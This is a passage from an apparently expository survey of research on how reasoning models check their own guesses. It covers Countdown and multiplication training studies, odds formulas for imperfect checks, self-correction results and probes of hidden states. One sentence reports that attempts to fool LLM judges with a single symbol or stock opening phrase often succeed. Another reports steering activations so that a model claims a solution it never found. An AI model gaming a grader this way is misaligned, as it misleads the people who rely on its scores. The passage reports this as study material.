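The habits can also come from more general text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical web collections, the researchers found few instances of verification or backtracking. They then had a larger Qwen model rewrite selected documents as questions with written-out reasoning and answers, in one version with the behaviours and one without. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the version with the behaviours, but it improved little after training on the other. The same model had rewritten both sets,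 so exposure to Qwen's general style can't explain the difference.

### Countdown against multiplication

A habit of checking should help only if the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, therefore studied the verification-generation gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing correct ones. On Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B was better at judging a proposed expression than at finding one. On multiplication of long numbers without a calculator, where the obvious check is to redo the whole multiplication, it had little ability to verify its own work.

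Before any reinforcement learning, Countdown chains with more rounds of guessing and checking already had a higher pass@$k$ at every $k$ plotted. The researchers then trained the model with different limits on answer length. On Countdown, accuracy rose steadily as the limit increased from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and the chains grew to use the extra tokens. On multiplication, accuracy improved between limits of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and then levelled off, while chain length fluctuated well below the limit.

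The contrast was sharper when the model could write more at test time than it had in training. On Countdown, it kept improving at 8 to 16 times the training limit, but on multiplication, 16 times as many tokens improved accuracy by no more than 2%.

The researchers then taught the model to verify multiplication. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions in which a larger model repeatedly checked intermediate products, then ran the same reinforcement learning. This time the chains of thought grew longer and extra tokens helped, much as on Countdown. Some of the higher accuracy may come from better calculation, since the fine-tuning also showed the model good worked multiplications, but better calculation is a less natural explanation for why extra tokens began to help.

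Further guesses in a chain of thought, like separate samples, help only if the model can recognise a right answer. If it cannot, accuracy can improve only through a better first guess.

The Countdown result is hard to fully reconcile with the one from Gandhi and colleagues, whose Llama-3.2-3B barely checked its work and gained little. The two teams used different training algorithms and token limits, which may explain part of the difference. A model might also be good at judging answers but seldom do it unprompted.

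### What wrong answers contribute

Setlur and colleagues found that the updates from wrong attempts, which they call the negative gradient, do much to lengthen chains.

A wrong attempt that fits within the limit finishes with an end token. Penalising the attempt makes the model less likely to stop at that point. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, at least one other token must become more likely. If the model sometimes continues with "Wait" and another check, that continuation can become more likely. If the longer chain then reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces it.

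To test this, the researchers repeated the training without the updates from wrong attempts. On Countdown, the number of checks and the length of the chains stopped growing, and accuracy was lower. The model also tried fewer different equations, and on harder mathematics its long answers more often ended in repeated text. On multiplication, where the model couldn't check well, removing these updates made much less difference.

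The same pattern appeared in a simple simulation with perfect checking. At each step, a program could stop or choose one of 100 actions, only one of which was correct. At first it usually stopped too soon. When training included updates from wrong attempts, the average attempt grew from 15 to 45 actions, then shortened once the correct action had become likely. Without those updates, neither the length nor the reward increased.

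The model needs enough tokens to check a conjecture and try another if it fails. A chain that hits the token limit counts as wrong, so a low limit on hard problems trains the model to settle on an answer early. But learning from very long chains is noisier, so a high limit can also hurt. When tested with a limit of 16,000 tokens, a model trained with that limit did worse than one trained with a limit of 8,000.

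Setlur and colleagues therefore started with easy problems at 8,000 tokens and moved to harder ones at 16,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, another small Alibaba model, this schedule raised pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 35.5% to 43.8%. Pass@32 rose much less, from 65.2% to 67.2%.

### A search that models failed to learn

Another approach is to write out a working search and train a model to imitate it. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, tried this on puzzles made up of a few equations. Symbols stand for digits, the operation behind each operator sign is hidden, and the numbers may be written backwards. The solver has to find digits and operations that satisfy all the equations. A program that backtracks through the possibilities answered about 71% of the puzzles.

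Patel turned the program's steps into written chains and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Patel tried eleven ways of writing the chains, as well as reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes, but accuracy stayed between 1% and 7%.

In 100 of the model's chains, the arithmetic on the lines that ruled out candidates was correct 97% to 100% of the time, but the conclusions on those lines were right only 16% to 57% of the time, depending on the kind of line. In one case, the model needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. In the training chains, the phrase for rejecting a candidate appeared only where it was true. Patel argues that the model learned to write the phrase after a line of that form, regardless of the numbers.

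Reinforcement learning could not fix this, because almost no attempt at a real puzzle succeeded, which left almost nothing to reinforce. When Patel told the model which digit each symbol stood for, so that it could work straight through the equations, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%.

Countdown also requires a search, so at least some searches fit into a chain of thought. But the model can check each Countdown guess on its own with one comparison, and if it forgets an earlier guess, it only repeats some work. In the symbol puzzles, it has to judge each digit together with the others and keep track of what every equation has ruled out. One false rejection can rule out the solution for good.

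Results on a second task suggest that it matters who wrote the training chains. The model had to infer a hidden rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Training on chains written by hand left accuracy at about 5%. Patel found that these chains always jumped to the correct rule without really searching for it, since their author already knew the answer. Training on the model's own successful chains, which recorded searches it had been able to carry out, raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

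Patel's experiments capped each answer at 7,680 tokens, and the two largest models attempted only 20 symbol puzzles each, without fine-tuning. Stronger reasoning models with longer chains might do better. The winning system in the competition that supplied the puzzles had memorised a catalogue of 4,205 entries listing possible solutions, so its chains of thought only had to recall and check candidates, not search for them.

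## Why checked guesses raise first-answer accuracy

A chain of thought can contain many conjectures, but the model submits only one answer. That answer will be right more often than the model's first guess if four premises hold:

1. Right conjectures turn up at some rate. On a given problem, each guess is right with a probability $p$ above zero.
2. The model's check favours right conjectures over wrong ones.
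3. The check decides what the model keeps. The model submits a conjecture that passes and replaces one that fails.
4. Failures are not all the same failure. After a wrong guess, the model can still produce a right one.

We can derive the size of the gain from $p$ and the reliability of the check, but the evidence on whether real models meet the premises of that derivation is more mixed.

### A perfect check

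Setlur and colleagues explained their Countdown results with a simple model. In it, a chain contains up to $k$ independent guesses in a row, and the check is always right, so the chain stops at the first correct guess. They call this the $p^k$ model, where $p$ is the probability that a guess fails, because the chain fails only if all $k$ guesses do. If $p$ instead denotes the probability that a guess succeeds, the chain's accuracy is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, which is the pass@$k$ formula.

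If guesses are right 10% of the time and the model has 20 tries, all of them fail with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the chain succeeds 88% of the time. The chain's pass@1 equals the pass@20 of single guesses because the model does the grading that would otherwise require an oracle. This equality holds for each problem, so it also holds for the average over a test. Because the chain stops at the first success, it makes 8.8 guesses on average instead of 20.

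### A check that makes mistakes

Now suppose that the check passes a right guess with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, the rate of false acceptance. Each guess has three possible outcomes. The check accepts a right guess with probability $pt$, accepts a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$, or rejects the guess, in which case the model tries again. Rejections only postpone the result, so if the model can go on for as long as it likes, its answer is right with probability

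$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$\text{odds for an accepted answer} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the check multiplies the odds by 18. If guesses are right 10% of the time, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, so the ceiling is 67%. If they are right 1% of the time, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, so the ceiling is 15%.

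The table gives the probability that the model has accepted a right answer within a given number of guesses.

| Guesses allowed | $p$ = 10%, perfect check | $p$ = 10%, imperfect check | $p$ = 1%, perfect check | $p$ = 1%, imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 99% | 67% | 39% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 100% | 15% |

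For the first few guesses, the two checks give similar results. After that the imperfect check falls behind, because each further guess is also another chance to accept a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) derives the same kind of limit for programs that a system resamples until one passes its tests. More computing can't remove this limit, because resampling doesn't make the tests stricter.

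Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling more than recognising right answers more reliably does. Halving $f$ to 0.025 raises the ceiling from 67% to 80%, while raising $t$ from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 raises it only to 69%. Halving both $t$ and $f$ leaves the ceiling unchanged, but the model then needs about 15 guesses on average instead of 7.

A check helps whenever $t$ is greater than $f$, because it then multiplies the odds by more than 1. Even a poor check with $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.4$ raises accuracy from 10% to 12%. If the two rates are equal, the check changes nothing, and if $f$ is larger, it lowers accuracy. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that retries each rejected step of a solution. They proved that, given unlimited attempts, retrying helps exactly when the rates of false acceptance and false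 rejection add up to less than 1. The rate of false rejection is $1 - t$, so this is the same condition as $t > f$.

False rejections matter more when attempts are limited. Yu and colleagues trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply long numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles while checking each step. Retrying rejected steps improved most of the models but badly hurt one of the smallest multiplication models, which rejected too many of its correct steps.

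Observations of a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, also suggest that the two kinds of error have different effects. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the model's chains through logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks, and compared chains of the same length on the same task. When a chain contained a result that its earlier results did not permit, the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high. The model's own checks seldom caught such results. When a chain rejected a workable hypothesis for a false reason, the odds of a wrong answer were 0.87 times as high as usual, but the part of the search that followed from the rejection typically used more than a third of the chain's tokens.

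### Checking one step at a time

When a model's complete solutions to a problem are almost never right, checking them can raise its accuracy only slightly, even if the check is good. Checking parts of a solution can raise accuracy much more.

Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. Even with a perfect check of the final answer, the model would need about a million whole attempts. If it can check each step before going on, it needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all.

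Checking saves more step attempts when the model detects errors sooner. If it can check only after every fifth step, each block of five steps succeeds once in 32 tries on average, so four blocks take $4 \times 32 \times 5 = 640$ step attempts.

| The model checks after | Average number of step attempts |
|---|---|
| Every step | 40 |
| Every 5 steps | 640 |
| Every 10 steps | 20,480 |
| All 20 steps | about 21 million |

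An imperfect check also raises accuracy far more when the model applies it to each step rather than only to whole solutions. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, an accepted step is right with probability 18/19, or 94.7%. All 20 accepted steps are right with probability 34%, and getting them takes about 42 attempts. If the model applied the same check only to whole solutions, its accuracy could not exceed about 1 in 58,000.

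Errors still add up over a long solution. To get all 20 steps right 90% of the time with $t = 0.9$, the model would have to pass fewer than one in 200 wrong steps.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, proved a more general version of this advantage. A check on unfinished text can make a generation problem tractable that would be intractable without it. In their tests, letting the program erase the last few tokens and try again also helped. But their proof assumes a powerful check that can decide whether an unfinished text can still be completed successfully.

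### Steps that the model can't judge alone

Many steps can be correct without being useful. In the Countdown puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, the step 30 + 4 = 34 would pass a check of its arithmetic, but it is a dead end because no combination of 34, 25 and 3 gives 32.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty in written mathematics in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026). A model may restate the problem or list its conditions, and a step checker scores these steps highly even though they bring the solution no closer to the answer. They therefore trained a second scoring model to predict whether an unfinished solution would end in the right answer. A reasoning model has no such outside help while it reasons, so it may have to follow a step for a while to find out whether it leads towards the answer.

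Backtracking can make up for some of this. Yu and colleagues analysed a second procedure, in which the model also discards the previous step if a set number of attempts to continue from it fail. They proved that this beats simple retrying on long enough problems, provided the set number is large enough and the model rejects continuations more often after a wrong step than after a right one.

Their experiments agree with the proof. The procedure helped on Sudoku, where a wrong entry leads to visible clashes in a row, column or block. It gave no advantage on multiplication, where a wrong intermediate sum looks like any other number until the model calculates it again. The estimate of 40 step attempts therefore applies to problems whose errors show up almost at once. If an error stays hidden for ten steps, the number of attempts is closer to the 20,480 in the table.

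### A check that shares the guess's error

So far we have assumed that $f$ is the same for every wrong answer. In practice, the mistake that produced a guess can also mislead the check. A model that thinks 1 is prime will count nine primes below 20 instead of eight, and will count nine again if it rechecks the list.

One such error can bring the ceiling down a long way. Suppose that guesses are right 10% of the time, that 30% of them are a single wrong answer which always passes, and that the other 60% are wrong answers which pass 5% of the time. With $t = 0.9$, the ceiling is

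$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.30 + 0.03} \approx 21\%$$

instead of 67%. More guesses would not help, since most of the accepted answers would be the shared error.

The same problem limits the value of checking twice. If two checks make their mistakes independently and an answer has to pass both, each check multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 18, and the ceiling rises from 67% to 97%. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, it adds nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also treats the errors of repeated checks by outside verifiers as correlated when it calculates how many checks to run.

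There is also some evidence that checks fail more often when guesses do. On two sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that models with lower accuracy on a single attempt also had more wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found the same link on newer sets. The tests in these studies came from outside the model, so they don't measure implicit self-verification. But if a model's own checks behave similarly, $f$ will be highest on the problems where $p$ is lowest. With $p = 0.01$ and $f = 0.2$, the ceiling is 4%, compared with 15% when $f$ is 0.05.

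### A verdict that the model ignores

A good check is of no use if the model submits rejected answers anyway. If it submits one in five of them, right guesses get through with probability 0.92 instead of 0.9, but wrong ones with probability 0.24 instead of 0.05. At $p = 0.1$, this lowers the ceiling on first-answer accuracy from 67% to 30%.

In the chains that Li and colleagues followed, Qwen3-8B sometimes committed to an answer that contradicted the task or its own earlier results. Chains with such a contradiction had about ten times the usual odds of ending wrong. The model doesn't always detect these contradictions, however, so not all of these are cases in which it rejected an answer and then gave it anyway.

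### The same failure again

A model can repeat a wrong answer many times without violating the fourth premise or invalidating the $p^k$ formula. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, drew separate answers to 500 competition mathematics problems and found that 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. The wrong answers clustered, but the samples were still independent, because each new sample had the same chance of being right as the one before.

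Within a chain, a failure can lower the chance that the next guess is right. Suppose half of all chains begin with a false assumption that the model never revises, so every guess in them is wrong. In the other half, each guess is right 20% of the time. The first guess is still right 10% of the time overall, but after 20 guesses with a perfect check, only 49% of chains have succeeded. Twenty separate attempts would reach 88%, the same as 20 independent guesses, because each attempt starts afresh and could avoid the assumption.

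The harm can also build up gradually. If each failure reduces the next guess's chance of being right by a fifth, from 10% to 8% to 6.4% and so on, an endless chain with a perfect check succeeds only 40% of the time. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, it succeeds about 32% of the time. Yu and colleagues also considered this decline, because repeated failure suggests that the model understands the problem poorly. They derived a condition that guarantees retrying helps, and it is stricter than $t > f$.

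Several observations suggest such dependence is common. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first reasoning step is wrong, the final answer is usually wrong too. However, a hard problem could cause both errors without the first causing the second, which weakens this evidence.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compares a student model with the teacher it was meant to copy, starting both from the same unfinished reasoning chain. The teacher found the mistake immediately. In two of its continuations, the student derived the same wrong condition and reached the same contradiction two or three more times before finding the mistake.

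Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, studied a related failure in three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Among chains that failed on the 2025 AIME, they counted those with loops, in which the model repeatedly resumed from a point it had already rejected. With random sampling, loops appeared in 48% of the failed chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 38% from the 7-billion model and 28% from the 14-billion model. The shares were higher, from 83% down to 44%, when the program always chose the most likely token. Larger models looped less, but all three often violated the fourth premise.

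### Learning from a failed guess

Dependence between guesses can also help the model. If there are ten candidate answers and the model picks one at random each time, it finds the right one within five guesses 41% of the time. If it rules out each wrong answer after trying it, it finds the right one within five guesses 50% of the time and within ten guesses every time.

Chen and colleagues observed an effect of this kind when they put a model's previous wrong answer into its context. On average over two models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, the next answer repeated the wrong one 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with it. They then built a procedure that showed the model its last attempt with the feedback and started afresh every five attempts. Within 24 attempts per problem, it raised the share of problems solved from 77.4% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B,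 and from 78.2% to 84.5% for a second open model, Olmo-3-7B. The models made these gains with reliable feedback from an outside checker, and a model's own checks may help it less.

The model can gain much more if it can find the step where it went wrong. A problem with 20 steps and two options at each has about a million possible solutions. Rejecting the first step rules out half of them, whereas rejecting a complete solution rules out only that one.

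Wolf and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. In their setting, the model makes an attempt, marks a step in it as wrong, and tries again with all earlier attempts and marks still in the context. Each mark multiplies the step's odds relative to its alternatives by a fixed factor below 1. In their simulations the factor was about 0.61, so a wrong step that started out nine times as likely as the right one would become the less likely of the two after five marks.

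The number of attempts needed then provably grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, while for independent attempts it can grow exponentially. The proof requires that the correct next step always has some minimum probability, that the model finds the earliest error reasonably often, at least after meeting the same error several times, and that it never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong. The result still holds if the model wrongly marks a limited number of correct steps.

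The model needs to find the earliest error. If it marks only errors in the second half of a 20-step solution until none are left there, its chance of getting the first step right can stay the same through more than a thousand failed attempts. Remembering its failures then gives it no real advantage over starting again each time.

The loops that Wolf and colleagues counted show that real models don't fully meet these conditions, but another of their experiments suggests that some chains do make this kind of progress. They cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains about every 1,000 tokens and had the model give 100 final answers from each point. In chains that ended correctly, the share of right answers usually climbed in several stages, with some setbacks. In chains that failed, the share stayed low and fluctuated. Most of the model's self-corrections barely changed its chance of success,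 and some reduced it, but a few raised it sharply.

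## Whether a model can judge its own conjectures

The second premise is that a model's check passes right conjectures more often than wrong ones. This holds in Countdown, even though the same parameters produce both the conjecture and the verdict, because checking an expression takes far less work than finding one. On other problems the advantage is smaller or absent, and it also varies with the model and with how the check works.

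### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the verification-generation gap, a model's advantage at judging answers over producing them, by letting models filter their own answers. A model writes 128 answers to each question and then judges every one of them. A program discards the answers with poor verdicts, and the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

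Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% among all the answers and 60% among those kept, a gap of 20 points. For a yes-or-no check on a single problem, the accuracy of the kept answers is the ceiling derived in the previous section, so the gap is positive exactly when $t > f$.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. In the example, it is 20/60, or a third.

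Other researchers define the gap differently. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a verifier picks one of several answers, and the gap is positive if its picks are right more often than single answers. A majority vote counts as a verifier under that definition, so a model can show a gap without judging anything. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare a model's accuracy on questions like "What is the capital of France?" with its accuracy on questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?" The second kind is easier to guess, so they subtract the score a verifier would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

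They also note that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". A test that uses candidates the model didn't generate can therefore overstate how well it judges its own conjectures, because the wrong conjectures in its own chain were plausible enough for it to write down.

A small gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them can mean that it judges badly, or that it has learned to answer as well as it judges. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained the models on the results. The average gap shrank by 26% to 40%, while accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points.

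Song and colleagues tested whether base models of up to 72 billion parameters could improve their accuracy on school and competition mathematics by filtering their own answers. The smallest models gained nothing or lost accuracy, even though they solved a fair number of problems. When the models reasoned before scoring an answer, the relative gain from filtering grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining. The team also had models judge each other's answers. Filtering helped more when the judge was stronger, but less when the model that wrote the answers was stronger, because its mistakes were harder to find. A model that improves at both answering and judging therefore has to find subtler mistakes. All these models wrote at most 512 tokens per answer and had no reasoning training, so the results describe how well models judge their own answers before such training.

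### Which answers are easy to check

Answers to equations and puzzles are relatively easy to check. Substituting a number into an equation, or looking for repeated digits in the rows and columns of a Sudoku, takes a few short steps, however long the search for the solution took. But a check with few steps can still be too hard for a particular model. On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering its answers. The 72-billion version solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics during pretraining but hardly any checked Sudoku.

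With code, the advantage of checking depends largely on running the tests. If the model can only predict the results, the same misunderstanding that caused a bug can lead it to predict that the tests will pass.

Long multiplication allows some quick checks. The product of 38 and 47 must end in 6, because 8 × 7 = 56, and it must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 9. The correct result, 1,786, passes both tests, but so does 1,876, which has two digits swapped. Ruling out the wrong result requires a more sensitive check, and often redoing the whole multiplication.

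A model checking a recalled fact often has nothing to calculate. On 3,610 trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% correctly. They argue that a fact either appeared in the model's training data or didn't, and that asking the model again adds no information.

Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with enough repetition. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones fell sharply, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither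 recognise nor state the right values for the least documented events, could recognise but not state them for better documented events, and could do both for the best documented.

The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues gave models the right answer and asked whether it was correct, whereas Song's models had to sort their own answers. In a chain of thought, recognising a name helps a model only if it first proposes that name as a conjecture. Models can also accept too many answers. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

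Long proofs are also hard to check because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. A checker that flags 90% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones would pass a correct 20-step proof 67% of the time, but a correct 200-step proof only 2% of the time. A more lenient checker would pass more correct proofs, but also more faulty ones.

Models may also judge their own answers leniently by default. *When Verification Fails* (2026) argues that most training tasks reward finding some evidence for a claim, while proper verification has to confirm every condition. In the study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged its own answers to 200 AIME problems and 200 GPQA Diamond questions. Instructions to check the conditions more strictly made its rejections more accurate, which suggests that it had some judging ability it did not normally use.

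### Asking a model to correct itself

Before o1, the best-known evidence on self-checking was negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have a model answer a question, write feedback on its answer, and then answer again using that feedback. The model could go through up to two rounds of feedback and revision, with no outside information about whether it was right.

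Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the true answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows results with and without the true answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After up to two rounds, stopping when right | After two unaided rounds |
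|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

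The wording of the request explains part of the drop in accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round of a prompt that asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58% after a neutral request to verify the answer. With the neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo answered one fewer question correctly out of 200 on GSM8K, and one fewer on CommonSenseQA. For the strongest models, the safer conclusion is that reviewing their answers without outside help added nothing.

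None of these models had the kind of reasoning training that o1 later received, and their reviews were prompted rather than self-initiated. RLVR also discourages bad checks, because the model loses the reward if a check leads it to abandon a right answer.

Training can also improve a model's judgement directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models that practised verifying solutions became much more accurate at judging their own work and other models' work, and needed far fewer tokens to solve a problem. The 2023 result therefore describes a weakness of models at the time, which training can reduce.

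### Choosing among 200 answers

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) shows how well a model can judge its own solutions when given enough computation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then judged each one many times, up to 50 in the main experiments. For each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs and searched this version for errors. The method then selected the solution with the best average verdict.

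When the leading solutions scored within 5% of one another but disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs. It found where the two solutions diverged and decided which was correct at that point. The table gives the number of problems solved on MATH and on two parts of LiveBench, another public benchmark.

| Submitted answer | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
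|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Best average verdict | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Best average verdict, with comparisons | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, a single answer | 428 | 131 | 95 |

On MATH, choosing a solution using thousands of the model's own verdicts per problem was slightly less accurate than a simple vote. The top three solutions to a problem had an average score of nearly 90%, so the verdicts barely separated them. Comparing solutions with each other then corrected the choice on ten problems. Zhao and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding that language models often overlook a mistake in a complete solution but can identify it once they know where to look. Comparing two solutions that disagree gives them that location. Calculating a result in two ways within a single chain of thought can give the same kind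 of hint.

The verdicts did much better on some problems. One AIME problem asks for the number of triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That solution's verdicts averaged 0.98, while none of the 124 scored above 0.36. This case is hand-picked, but it shows that a model can recognise a correct answer it almost never produces.

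When at least one sampled solution was right, the model chose correctly more often as the number of samples grew, even though there were also more wrong solutions to choose from. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to larger sets being more likely to include a right solution that is also clear and complete.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems mean little. The method also relies on far more checking than a chain of thought normally contains. Zhao and colleagues found that frontier models of the time were remarkably poor verifiers without such help.

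### How often models accept wrong answers

A model's overall accuracy as a judge may not reveal a tendency to approve answers. In Song's experiments, models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, and every model gave 10 most often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Acceptance by that model multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 2.5, compared with 18 for the check in the previous section's example.

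Some judges instead reject too many right answers. One scoring model trained for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. However, the wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

The review also covers attempts to fool judges with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, these attempts succeeded 81% of the time against Llama-3-70B, 15% against GPT-4o and 6% against o1. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes a model a more careful judge, though o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways.

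These tests mostly measure how models judge answers supplied by others. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared this with how models judge their own answers, using questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and other models' answers, all of them wrong, so every acceptance was a mistake. Even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and which model had written the answer, all six accepted their own errors more readily than those of others. This pattern would be expected if the errors that produce a wrong guess also affect the check. If the result carries over to mathematics, error rates measured on other models' answers understate how often a model accepts wrong conjectures in its own chain of thought.

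Combining different kinds of check can offset some of this. Song and colleagues asked Qwen-2 72B for a verdict in three ways, each of which raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points on its own. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

A model's written verdict may not reflect everything it has computed about an answer. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which later computations use. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states carry information about that property.

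Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a chain of thought was correct. They split chains from six open reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had another model extract the answer from each part and compare it with the correct one. The probe's input was the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the end of the part. In many cases, a weighted sum of the numbers in that state was enough to predict correctness well.

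A common measure of such a classifier is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probes reached 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic questions. For one with 32 billion parameters, they exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems.

The scores were also mostly well calibrated, so answers scored 0.8, for example, were right about 80% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make scores useful. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that a check giving every answer the average success rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

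Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end chains early. Once the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, the model stopped and submitted that answer. This reduced token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The models had often continued reasoning after reaching an answer that their hidden states indicated was probably right.

The probe does not show that the model uses this information. It learned from the true answers, which the model doesn't have, and it may pick up a pattern that doesn't affect the model's decisions. It may also respond partly to the problem's difficulty, since answers to easy problems are more often right. That could help explain why probes did better than chance well before the model had written the answer. A probe trained on grade-school problems also transferred unevenly, working nearly as well on MATH but reaching a ranking score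 of only 0.56 on the logic questions.

When Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on an ordinary Llama model of the same size, the signal was much weaker. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens self-verification. Another possible reason is that the reasoning model may already have checked the answer in the long text that precedes the probed hidden states, which would give the probe more evidence.

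### How one small model recognises a solution

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this on Countdown in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters using the R1-Zero recipe until its chains of thought took a fixed form. The model listed one attempt after another and marked each either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number, so the researchers knew exactly where each verdict began.

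In most layers, a probe applied just before the verdict distinguished right attempts from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state could reverse the verdict, so that the model reported a solution it had not found.

Lee and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that make the comparison. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the puzzle's target number when the model reached a correct result. Switching off these heads disabled verification, and switching off three well-chosen ones among them was enough. The model then no longer identified a correct result, and its next words resembled those after a failed attempt.

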